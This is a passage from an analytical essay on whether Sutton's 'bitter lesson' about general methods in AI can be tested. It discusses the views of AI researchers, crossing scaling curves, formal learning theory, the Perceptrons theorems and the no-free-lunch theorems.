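Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because people become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He said he was speculating about the reason. "Always" is too strong, since AlphaGo succeeded using human games and DeepMind was still able to drop them soon afterwards. Sutton was less categorical about the lesson later in the interview, when he called it "an empirical observation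 about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

By 2026 Sutton saw language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that training on the internet had let developers use far more compute, but that the limited supply of human text would now hold the models back. This position is coherent, but it lets him count both the models' success and any eventual failure as support for the lesson. He also forecasts that systems that learn mainly from experience will overtake systems that start from human text. This forecast is more informative because it could turn out to be wrong.

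### Replies from Patel and Marcus

*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel's October 2025 reply, begins with the best version of Sutton's argument he could construct. In that version, developers use most of a language model's compute to run it, and the model learns nothing while it runs. Even in training, it needs the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Nearly all of that comes from people, whose output can't grow as fast as the supply of chips. If the bitter lesson is to use compute in the most scalable way, language models fall well short.

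Patel disagrees about how to get to something better. He thinks imitating people gives a model the starting point it needs to learn from experience. Suppose a model chooses at random among 50,000 tokens and a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long. Its chance of success is about one in 10⁴⁷, so in practice it will never earn a reward to learn from. A model that has read some textbooks might succeed once in a hundred attempts, which is enough to learn from. Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, a comparison he borrows from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Fossil fuel will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without it.

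Patel concedes that language models can't learn continually on the job, need far too many examples, and depend on data that will run out. He also thinks a system that starts from nothing will probably outperform all others one day. If language models lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), he expects their successors to follow Sutton's vision. Patel and Sutton therefore largely agree about the long run, but they disagree about what a laboratory should build now. AlphaGo supports Patel on this point because it was already better than any human player when AlphaZero replaced it.

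Gary Marcus took the interview as a vindication. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he wrote that when Sutton "sounds exactly like me", it is game over for the idea that scaling language models is enough. Both men want systems with a model of the world and think prediction alone is too limited. But Marcus wants to build in more, including symbolic methods and innate constraints, while Sutton objects that language models already contain too much human knowledge. If Sutton is right about why language models fall short, Marcus's remedy would make the problem worse. Marcus acknowledges the difference and suggests spending a small fraction of the current investment in language models on testing both ideas.

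### When one kind of scaling slows

Developers have also responded to the shortage of human text by using compute differently. The engineer Peike Li says "there's always another axis to scale". In Li's account, pre-training was the main axis from 2020 until developers ran short of data in 2024. They then turned to reinforcement learning, but good rewards became hard to design. After that they turned to search at the time of use, in which a model reasons for longer or tries several solutions before it answers. Longer reasoning then brought diminishing gains, and Li expects the next axis to be teams of agents, in which several copies of a model might divide up a programming project and check each other's work.

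Amodei describes the first of these changes as a continuation. He says pre-training still brings gains and reinforcement learning now behaves the same way. He told Patel that performance on maths contests and many other tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training raises a score from 40 to 50, another tenfold increase should raise it to 60. Patel noted that, unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law.

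Sutskever sees a bigger change. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Pre-training had given companies a low-risk way to invest because they knew more data and compute would produce a better model. Now the data is running out, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He expects a return to research, "just with big computers". He had heard that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but said "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because he thought the question was whether they could use the compute more productively. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

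Reinforcement learning also brings back some of the human work that pre-training had made unnecessary. In pre-training, Sutskever told Patel, developers didn't have to think hard about which data to use, because they used everything. In reinforcement learning, people have to design the tasks and the rewards, and he has heard that all the companies have teams doing this. He suspects that they take ideas from the tests they want their models to do well on. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also by Patel, treats this as a sign that the laboratories expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job, so they build in economically valuable skills beforehand.

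Amodei rejects that interpretation. He says Anthropic trains on many kinds of task so that the model will generalise to new ones, as a broad sample of the web helped GPT-2 to do, and doesn't try to teach every skill separately. Li takes a middle view, in which "human knowledge keeps moving upstream" as machines take over the work below. People stop designing features and start designing objectives, and later they may only design evaluations. This is plausible as history, but it weakens the soft reading of the lesson, because general methods haven't eliminated human knowledge if it always moves somewhere else.

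Sutton doesn't think another axis for language models will be enough. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He told reporters in Shanghai that month that he was somewhat disappointed the industry had concentrated on human data for eight years. He predicted that within another eight years learning from experience would be as widely accepted as language models are now, according to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026). *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports his admission that he can't yet implement his own design, OaK, and that general intelligence may take five, ten or even 20 years.

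Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, also left the mainstream when he quit Meta to develop "world models" at his company AMI (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). A world model in LeCun's sense learns how physical things behave and predicts the results of actions. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models are good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that the next breakthrough won't come from them. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move. Amodei would add that evolution prepared the teenager's brain, whereas a language model starts from random numbers.

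Sutton, LeCun and Amodei all favour learning with large amounts of compute, so each can claim to follow the bitter lesson. They disagree about where a system should get its data. Each also leads a company that is pursuing his own answer, so their statements are good evidence of what they are building but much weaker evidence that it will work.

### A prediction or a repair?

Suppose a company says in 2023 that pre-trained models will keep improving as they get larger, and in 2025 says that reinforcement learning is now the main source of improvement. If the company predicted this change, the change supports its theory. If it said only that "scaling" would work, and then used the word for whatever worked next, it has protected the theory from evidence that might have counted against it.

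Amodei can reasonably claim to have made a prediction. He says that when OpenAI and DeepMind were already using reinforcement learning on games, his 2017 document covered scaling in general and named reinforcement learning as one of the objectives that could scale. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, concludes that he probably isn't rewriting the story to fit later events. But he was recalling the document's list of factors nine years later, and the list as he gave it is very broad, since almost any successful system uses plenty of compute, good data and a suitable objective. He didn't mention any forecast of when reinforcement learning would become important or how much it would add.

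Goedecke writes in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that the blogger Gwern was the first person outside OpenAI to anticipate the potential of large language models. But a prediction in 2020 that pre-training would scale did not imply that reinforcement learning would take over from it. Gwern has since proposed a theory of why language models still lack flexible, human-like intelligence.

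Li's sequence looks more like a repair, at least in its earlier steps, because anyone can look back and call the latest successful technique the next axis. The step to teams of agents is a better test because Li named it in advance. A fair test would compare a team of ten agents with a single agent that has the same total compute. If the single agent does just as well, the team is only another way of spending compute on longer reasoning.

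For reinforcement learning, researchers could measure the effects of compute and human work separately. They could use ten times the compute on a fixed set of training tasks, then return to the original compute and have experts write ten times as many tasks. If the extra compute brings most of the improvement on new kinds of problem, Amodei is right that the same process is continuing. If the new tasks do, Rogers has the better explanation, and the cost of improving a model will depend heavily on experts' wages.

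Sutton predicted that the industry would accept learning from experience, but an industry can accept an idea because it is fashionable. A better test would copy DeepMind's comparison of human games with self-play. Researchers would give two systems the same compute and the same opportunities to act, but pre-train only one on human text. Patel expects the pre-trained system to win for now and lose eventually. Sutton hasn't said how much compute the other system would need to overtake it.

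## Can a claim about the long run be tested?

Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to win, but he hasn't said when. *The Bitter Lesson*, which calls general methods "ultimately the most effective", gives no date either. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means five, 20 or 100 years. Someone who accepts Sutton's claim still doesn't know whether built-in knowledge, computation or a mixture of the two will work best over the next five to ten years.

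The missing date also makes the claim very hard to test. If general methods lose in some domain this year, a supporter can say they will win later, and no number of defeats rules that out.

### Why no record of results can settle it

At its strongest, the claim is that in every domain there is a time after which general methods stay ahead. More exactly:

for every domain d there is a time T such that G(d, t) > K(d, t) at every time t after T

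G(d, t) is the performance of the best general method in domain d at time t, and K(d, t) is the performance of the best system that relies on built-in knowledge. Sutton may believe something weaker than a claim about the long run, since he told Patel that the lesson describes a particular period in history.

Each part of this formula makes the claim harder to test. Take speech recognition, with invented dates:

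1. "In 2030 the best general method will transcribe speech better than the best system with built-in phonetics." One fair comparison in 2030 settles this either way.
2. "General methods will lead from 2030 onwards." A defeat in 2041 would refute this. Nothing could verify it, because a defeat could always come later.
3. "General methods will lead from some year onwards." A defeat in 2041 now shows only that the lasting lead hasn't begun yet. A supporter can move the starting date to 2042, and move it again after the next defeat. A long run of victories doesn't verify the claim either.
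4. "The same is true in every domain." People keep finding new uses for computers, so even a final verdict on speech would leave other domains open.

In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called statements of this general kind "all-and-some" statements. They have the form "for every thing of one sort, there is some thing of another." One of his examples is that every substance dissolves in some solvent. A chemist who finds a solvent for a substance has found an instance of the rule, but trying a thousand liquids without success wouldn't refute it, since the next liquid might work.

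Some all-and-some statements are testable. Watkins compares "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate". An investigator can trace a person's life back to the umbilical cord, and finding someone who had started life in a test tube would refute the statement about mothers. Nobody knows where to look for a soul-mate, so a failed search doesn't refute the statement about soul-mates. The strong claim about general methods is like the second statement because it doesn't specify when to look.

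The claim about the long run is even harder to confirm than the claim about solvents. A chemist who dissolves a substance has proved that it has a solvent. But a general method that leads in speech recognition today could lose its lead later, so researchers can never be certain that the claim holds even in that one field.

Watkins also shows how quickly a claim loses content as its limits widen. If a mermaid lives in a certain stretch of sea and someone searches all of it, they will find her. If they can search only a random tenth of it, their chance is 10%. If the sea grows while the area they can search stays the same, the chance falls towards zero. The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose general methods will take the lead within a stated period, with every year equally likely, and a researcher can watch for ten years. The researcher has a 50% chance of seeing this if the period is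 20 years, and a 10% chance if it is 100 years. With no limit on the period, the claim gives the researcher no reason to expect anything in particular.

### What patient observation could settle

Certainty may be too much to ask. A researcher might settle for a rule for updating opinions that is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually and stay there, even if nobody can tell when this has happened. The philosopher Kevin Kelly worked out which questions allow such a rule, and Schulte and Juhl (1996) explain his results in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*.

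Suppose a jury compares the two kinds of speech recogniser every year and writes down 1 if built-in knowledge leads and 0 if general methods lead. The claim about speech is true if the 1s eventually stop. Schulte and Juhl discuss a hypothesis from physics with the same form, that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. In that case, a 1 stands for a year in which physicists discover a new kind.

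They prove that no rule can guarantee the right answer to such a question. The proof uses an imagined opponent who knows the rule and chooses the results. The opponent reports victories for built-in knowledge until the rule's verdict is that such victories will never end. The opponent then reports victories for general methods until the verdict is that they have taken the lead for good, and then switches back to built-in knowledge. Either the verdict keeps changing forever, or it settles and the opponent continues with the results that make it false.

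Real research has no such opponent, so a sensible rule may well reach the right answer, but guaranteeing that it will requires an assumption about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with swans. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Every finite record, such as 100 white and 50 black swans, fits both hypotheses. But an observer can start with either hypothesis and switch whenever the other colour makes up more than 70% of the swans seen so far. Because one hypothesis is assumed to be true, the exceptions to it eventually run out and the observer settles on it.

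A researcher can do the same with speech recognisers, by assuming that one kind will eventually take the lead for good and backing whichever has won more than 70% of the yearly comparisons. But the lead might keep changing hands, or the best systems might always be hybrids, which Nielsen thinks are often better than either pure approach. Even if the assumption is correct, the researcher won't know when the rule has reached its final answer.

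Philosophers object to this kind of guarantee much as Nielsen objects to Sutton. *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin 2018) explains that a rule can be guaranteed to reach the truth eventually and still behave arbitrarily in the short run. A researcher who ignored all evidence until the year 3000 and then followed the swan-watcher's rule would also be right in the end. Kelly and his colleagues responded by preferring rules that reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. This excludes many silly rules, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide what to fund this year.

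### When two curves cross

An invented example shows how much "ultimately" can hide. Method A contains a lot of built-in knowledge and method B very little. Let C be the compute available, in multiples of today's amount, and suppose that the errors of the two methods are

A: 0.5 · C^(−0.05)

B: C^(−0.10)

Today C is 1, so A's error is 0.5 and B's is 1. But B's error falls faster as compute grows. The errors are equal when C^0.05 = 2, which means C = 2²⁰, or about a million times today's compute. Both errors are then 0.25. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the crossover is about ten years away, and until then A has the lower error in every comparison.

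If B's exponent is 0.06 instead of 0.10, B still wins in the end, but the crossover comes at C = 2¹⁰⁰, after about 49 years. The table also includes a laboratory with a fixed budget, whose compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year.

| B's exponent | Compute at the crossover, relative to today | Years if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Years on a fixed budget |
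|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10⁶ | 10 | 35 |
| 0.07 | 10¹⁵ | 25 | 87 |
| 0.06 | 10³⁰ | 49 | 174 |
| 0.055 | 10⁶⁰ | 98 | 348 |
| 0.05 | No crossover | Never | Never |

"General methods ultimately win" is true in every row except the last, but the rows imply very different research plans. Nielsen guesses that computing power per unit of cost could still rise by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. That would be just enough for the first row but far too little for the others.

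Researchers could tell some of these rows apart now by training smaller versions of B. At a tenth of today's compute, B's error would be 1.26 with an exponent of 0.10 and 1.15 with an exponent of 0.06. But a small mistake in measuring the exponent can greatly change the date of the crossover. If researchers measure B's exponent as 0.06, give or take 0.01, the crossover could be 25 years away or never come.

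The example also assumes that nobody improves A. Suppose its designers find new knowledge that halves its error at every level of compute. With B's exponent at 0.10, the crossover moves from 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰ times today's compute, which adds almost ten years. If they halve A's error this way at least once every nine years, and B's designers find nothing comparable, B never catches up. B would eventually overtake each version of A, but only after a better version had replaced it. So general methods could eventually beat every particular system with built-in knowledge without ever taking a lasting lead.

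Real error curves may also have floors. If A and B have different floors, the method with the lower floor will have the lower error in the long run, whatever the exponents are. The floor is hard to estimate while the error is still far above it. A laboratory planning the next five years can mostly ignore the floors, but it should consider A's head start (the 0.5 in its formula), even though that makes no difference in the very long run.

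### Falling error and new abilities

People who favour large models often defend the scaling hypothesis, a related claim that AI systems become more capable as compute grows. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that evidence could falsify a weak version of the hypothesis but not a strong one. The weak version is that a model's error falls as a power law of training compute. The strong version is that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls.

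Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the weak version can be tested, because researchers can plot error against compute and check whether the points follow the curve. If the error stopped falling, the hypothesis would be false. But they find the weak version uninteresting by itself, since people care about lower error only if it brings new abilities. Many researchers expect that it will, because they think a model can predict its data well only by capturing the process that produced the data. Supporters of the strong version don't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so almost any outcome is compatible with it.

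The weak version is somewhat harder to falsify than this suggests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin put the exponent between 0.07 and 0.35 in one passage and between 0.1 and 0.35 in another. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models, which is below both ranges, although Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite that work in support of the weak version. A curve that flattens would also be ambiguous, because it would refute a power law that falls towards zero but could fit one with a floor. To make the weak version properly testable, researchers would have to state the exponent, the floor and the range of compute before they train the larger model.

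In its loosest wording, "New abilities will emerge," the strong version has no deadline, so an absence of new abilities can't refute it. But people can often predict how many surprises to expect without predicting each one. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but has a good idea of how many. A supporter of the strong version could choose 200 tasks that current models fail and predict that, with ten times the compute, at least five will jump from under 10% success to over 80%. Forecasters could list beforehand the tasks they expect to jump. The prediction would fail if fewer than five tasks jumped, or if the forecasters had named every one that did.

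Evidence already bears on whether the jumps are real. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a study of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT models, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that the apparent jumps disappeared when they measured how close each answer was instead of counting only fully correct answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily with scale, from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97%. If the tokens are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 74%. The improvement in each token is gradual, but the ability to do the sum seems to appear suddenly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use this result to criticise the strong version, but if evidence can count against sudden jumps, part of the strong version is testable.

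They are more persuasive about measurement. They call IQ scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3 "effectively meaningless", because nobody has shown that the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. This is a serious problem for claims about intelligence in general, but it matters much less to a laboratory that wants an accurate speech recogniser and can count the mistakes.

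Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and use several measures of success. Dario Amodei's more recent claim that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time is specific enough to register. If a tenfold increase in training time raised scores much less than the previous tenfold increase did, that would be evidence against the claim. But such a forecast covers steady improvement on an existing test and doesn't predict which new abilities will appear.

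### How much four victories prove

Finite evidence can still make a claim more or less probable. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, called it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific method. Most people who cite the history of AI also think that the four victories in chess, Go, speech and vision make the bitter lesson much more likely, rather than prove it.

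Four victories for general methods may be weaker evidence than they seem. An observation is discriminating evidence if it is more probable under one of two rival claims than under the other. Suppose a supporter of the bitter lesson thinks general methods have a 90% chance of winning in any domain with a long history of research. A more cautious colleague says 80%, because he expects built-in knowledge to keep its advantage in a few domains. If the four cases are independent, the probability of four victories is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, on the supporter's view and 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, on the colleague's. The victories are therefore 1.6 times as probable on the supporter's view, so someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the supporter's view a probability of 62%.

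The result depends on how likely the opponent thought the victories were. If the opponent had given general methods only a 30% chance in each domain, the same four victories would favour the supporter by 81 to 1. They are strong evidence against people who thought computation would rarely win, but few of today's critics hold that view. Danilo Rezende, for example, would also expect general methods to win at Go, where human knowledge is hard to write down. The victories are only weak evidence against people who think computation usually wins.

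How a writer chooses the cases matters even more. Suppose a writer looks at ten domains and describes four in which general methods won. The writer could almost certainly find four under either view, since even at 80% the chance of fewer than four victories in ten is below one in a thousand. A reader who knows only that the writer found four victories therefore learns almost nothing about which view is right. Sutton said he chose prominent cases, and he may not have chosen them because general methods won. But the more his choice depended on which methods won, the further the ratio falls from 1.6 towards 1. The cases also weren't fully independent, since the later victories in speech, vision and Go all relied on neural networks and the same improvements in chips.

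Watkins suggests a better way to collect evidence. Someone who wants to know if all swans are white should ask a swan-keeper whether he has ever seen one that wasn't, rather than how many white swans he has seen. In the example, the supporter gives a defeat for general methods a probability of 10% and the colleague gives it 20%, so one defeat favours the colleague by 2 to 1. Four victories and one defeat leave the colleague slightly ahead. Nielsen's example of factoring large integers might be such a defeat, but only if factoring is among the domains that the bitter lesson covers. A historian who listed the domains first and looked up the winners afterwards could collect better evidence, though it would take about 20 victories in a row to favour the supporter by 10 to 1.

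### What an untestable claim is good for

Scientists have often worked with ideas that no observation could refute. Watkins calls them "haunted-universe doctrines", after the haunted house. A visitor who hears rustling at night thinks the house is haunted, but a quiet night doesn't show that it isn't. Watkins's main example is determinism, the doctrine that every event has a cause. If scientists can't find the cause of some event, a determinist can always say that they haven't found it yet.

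Watkins denies that such doctrines are meaningless. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "gold is insoluble", so a chemist who believes the first won't propose the second. In practice, he says, a researcher's belief in determinism may amount to a resolve to keep looking for causes. Similarly, a researcher who accepts the bitter lesson will respond to a disappointing result by looking for a better learning algorithm or waiting for more compute, rather than concluding that general methods can't solve the problem. Watkins thinks this kind of stubbornness is sometimes more fruitful than accepting what experience seems to show. According to a synopsis by Banno (2020), his *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958) also covers historicism, broadly the idea that history follows laws. The bitter lesson is somewhat similar to that idea, since researchers draw it from the whole history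 of their field.

Untestable beliefs can also shape companies. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as making a start-up's bet that the scaling hypothesis is true. The bet affected OpenAI's hiring and organisation, and was one reason it created a profit-making company that could raise money for compute. Branwen added that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose. On this argument, the bet made sense even if the hypothesis was quite likely to be false.

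An untestable claim can also gain support from a testable theory that implies it. Watkins gives the example of biologists who inferred that a "missing link" between apes and humans must have existed somewhere. Nobody could refute that claim, but it followed from a theory of evolution for which they had other evidence. Suppose researchers developed a theory that gave the exponent and floor for each method in many domains, and it kept predicting the results of larger experiments. If the theory implied that B must eventually overtake A, they would have good reason to believe this long before it happened. The support would be only as good as the theory, though, and would be weakest for amounts of compute far beyond the experiments.

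But opposite doctrines can both be useful. "In every domain there is some human idea that would improve the best general method" is also an all-and-some statement, and it also directs research, since anyone who believes it will keep looking for such ideas. Watkins lists two opposing views in physics, the mechanical world-view of Descartes and Newton and the field view of Michael Faraday, among the doctrines that guided science. So the good work that the bitter lesson has inspired doesn't show that it is true. Its supporters would do better to point to new predictions that came true, which is how the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research programmes.

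### What a testable version must fix

A claim about the long run can be tested only if its author specifies in advance the domain, the measure of success, the rival method, the resource to count and the date.

The domain has to be narrow enough that success elsewhere can't count as success in it. For example, a victory in chess doesn't support a prediction of victory in medical diagnosis. The measure also matters because the winner can depend on it. In speech recognition, the system that gets the fewest words wrong may not be the one that makes the fewest errors of meaning.

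A fair test needs a definition of the rival method that covers hybrids, because otherwise both sides can count Deep Blue as a success. The rival method also needs comparable funding. If every laboratory stops working on systems with built-in knowledge, general methods will win the next comparison even if those systems were the better approach.

The resource could be training compute, compute during use, data, labour or total cost. In the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which program looks more efficient depends on the resource chosen.

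Adding a deadline can make an untestable claim testable. Watkins describes a man who repeatedly fails to find a cure for a disease. If the man believed that three years of hard research would produce a cure, three years of such research without one show that he was wrong. If he believes only that a cure exists, he can go on searching forever. Schulte and Juhl explain a theorem that makes this point more general. If a comparison has only a limited number of possible results each year, and a finite series of results is certain to settle a claim, then there is a latest year by which the claim must be settled, and that year can be worked out in advance. A claim with no such deadline is not guaranteed to be settled.

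A complete prediction might read: "By the end of 2031, a speech recogniser without a pronunciation dictionary will get fewer words wrong on new recordings of telephone calls than the best recogniser with one, if each team spends $10 million in total." A failure would refute the prediction but not the bitter lesson, because its supporters could say that speech recognition needs more time. To test the wider claim, they would have to choose perhaps 20 domains beforehand, make a prediction for each and state how many they expect to get right.

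Li's *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson* makes two claims with dates attached. The first is that by around 2032 people will talk about training models to imitate internet text as they now talk about hand-coded grammar rules, as a mistake that seemed clever at the time. The second concerns the thesis that there is always another "axis", or way of using more compute. Li would give up this thesis if, at the end of 2027, systems made of several agents still lead the major tests of ability and no new axis has improved compute efficiency more than tenfold on any of those tests.

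| | Around 2032 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Language models | Long tasks (METR), software repairs (SWE-bench), science questions (GPQA) |
| Measure | How people talk about pre-training | Top place, and a gain of more than tenfold |
| Rival method | None named | Any "new axis", not defined |
| Resource counted | None | Compute, without saying whether in training or in use |
| Date | Approximate | Exact |

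The 2032 claim gives a date but little else to test, since people could change how they talk about pre-training simply because of fashion. The 2027 test is much better because Li names the benchmarks, sets a threshold and relies on an outside organisation, Epoch AI, to track the gains.

But the thesis is too easy to save, because Li would give it up only if both conditions hold. Suppose a larger single model, pre-trained in the ordinary way, takes first place from the teams of agents on all three tests. The thesis would survive because the first condition is false, even though no new axis has appeared. It would also survive if a new technique reached the old score on GPQA with less than a tenth of the compute but didn't help on the other two tests. Li could fix this by dropping the first condition and requiring that reduction in compute on at least two of the three tests.

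Even then, the test would compare new ways of using compute with older ones, but Sutton compared general methods with built-in knowledge. If the next big gain came from thousands of experts writing training tasks, Li could count it as a new axis and Anna Rogers could count it as more human knowledge. To test Sutton's claim, Li would have to decide how to classify such a gain before the end of 2027.

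## Can a theorem decide between research strategies?

Researchers can check a theorem without waiting for the long run, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases. In the invented example of two crossing error curves, algebra proves that method B eventually overtakes method A. But the algebra doesn't show that any real speech recogniser follows either curve. Researchers have to find that out by building recognisers and measuring their errors.

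Arguments from a theorem to a research strategy all have to cross this gap. Written out in full, they run:

1. If certain assumptions hold, a conclusion follows.
2. The assumptions hold for the systems and problems that researchers work on.
3. So the conclusion holds for those systems and problems.
4. A laboratory with a particular goal should therefore choose one method over another.

Mathematicians can prove step 1, and software can check many of their proofs. Step 2 is an empirical claim, and people who cite theorems in debates about strategy often leave it out. Step 4 also needs a premise about what the laboratory wants, as Hempel pointed out. If step 2 is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem doesn't support it.

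### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It learned by adjusting its weights after each mistake. If any setting of the weights would classify all the examples correctly, the learning rule was certain to find one. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined which tasks have such a setting.

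The perceptrons that Minsky and Papert studied classify pictures made of black and white points. A perceptron has many detectors, each of which examines some of the points and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold.

Parity is the task of telling whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. Suppose a picture has two points, and a machine has a detector for each, with weights w₁ and w₂. The machine answers yes when the weights of the black points add up to more than a threshold θ. It must answer yes to one black point, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, and their sum is greater than 2θ. It must answer no when there are no black points, so θ is at least 0. The sum of the weights is therefore also greater than θ, and the machine wrongly answers yes to two black points. Training can't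 fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer in all these cases.

Minsky and Papert proved a much more general result, that a machine can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors examines every point in the picture. Suppose each detector examines at most k points. Moving the black points around doesn't change parity, so if a working machine exists, averaging its weights over every rearrangement of the points gives another working machine. The averaged machine's total depends only on the number of black points, and it is a polynomial of degree k or less in that number. In a picture with three points, the total must be above the threshold for one or three black points, but not for none or two. It therefore crosses the threshold three times, which takes a polynomial of degree at least three, so at least one detector must examine all three points. By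 the same argument, in a picture with a million points, at least one detector must examine all million.

They proved a similar result about connectedness, the task of telling whether the black points form a single connected figure. As the picture grows, at least one detector must examine more and more points, without limit. An ordinary program can do the task easily by tracing the figure from point to point.

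These theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights and limited detectors. A second layer solves the two-point problem. One unit is active when at least one point is black, another when both are, and the output unit answers yes if only the first is active. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could compute such things. They had no theorem about whether a layered network could learn to do so, which was an open problem. They offered "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called explaining or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

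Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran argues that this reading became the official one as symbolic AI established itself, with its own funding and authorities, and that the reading helped to justify the new arrangement. Specialists also interpreted the proofs in other ways. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history.

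Olazaran's account explains why many people wrongly inferred that mathematics had settled the debate, but it doesn't show that the funding decisions were bad. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train neural networks with several layers, and computers were slow. A funder could reasonably have preferred symbolic AI on those grounds alone.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training layered networks, and showed that such networks could learn small parity problems. Their results didn't refute Minsky and Papert's theorems, because layered networks fall outside the theorems' assumptions. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert replied that success on small problems was poor evidence about large ones. That was a fair objection at the time, and only experiments with much larger networks could answer it.

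### No free lunch

The best-known theorems in debates about general methods concern all possible problems at once. David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) considers programs that search a finite set of points for one with a good value, and averages each program's performance over every possible assignment of values to the points.

In a simple example, three points each have the value 0 or 1, and a program must find a 1 by examining as few of them as possible. One program examines them in the order 1, 2, 3, and another in the order 1, 3, 2.

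| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Points examined in order 1, 2, 3 | Points examined in order 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The eighth possibility, 0, 0, 0, has no 1 to find. The order 1, 2, 3 is better for one assignment and worse for another, and the totals are equal. A program that chose its next point after seeing the value of point 1 would do no better, because that value gives no information about the other two. Wolpert and Macready proved the same result for any finite number of points and values, as long as a program never examines the same point twice.

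Learning works the same way. Suppose a program has seen that points 1 and 2 both have the value 1 and must predict the value of point 3. Two assignments of 0s and 1s fit what it has seen: 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0. Any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other, so a program that predicts "the same as before" does no better on average than one that predicts "the opposite of before".

Critics of general methods can cite this result, but it applies equally to systems with built-in knowledge. They can argue that if no method is best for every problem, designers apparently have to fit each method to its subject, and Wolpert and Macready themselves recommended building in knowledge of the problem. But suppose the order 1, 3, 2 reflects an expert's advice that point 3 is a good place to look. The advice helps with 0, 0, 1 and does equal harm with 0, 1, 0. Expert knowledge has an advantage only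 if real problems are more often of the kind the expert expects, and the theorem doesn't assume that they are.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) uses the same point to defend general methods. The theorem counts every possible problem equally, but real problems share a lot of structure. The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself.

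If every string were equally likely, structured data would be rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so those programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the strings. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore average almost entirely over patternless problems, such as predicting coin tosses, at which nobody expects any method to do well. Real photographs, recordings and texts are full of patterns.

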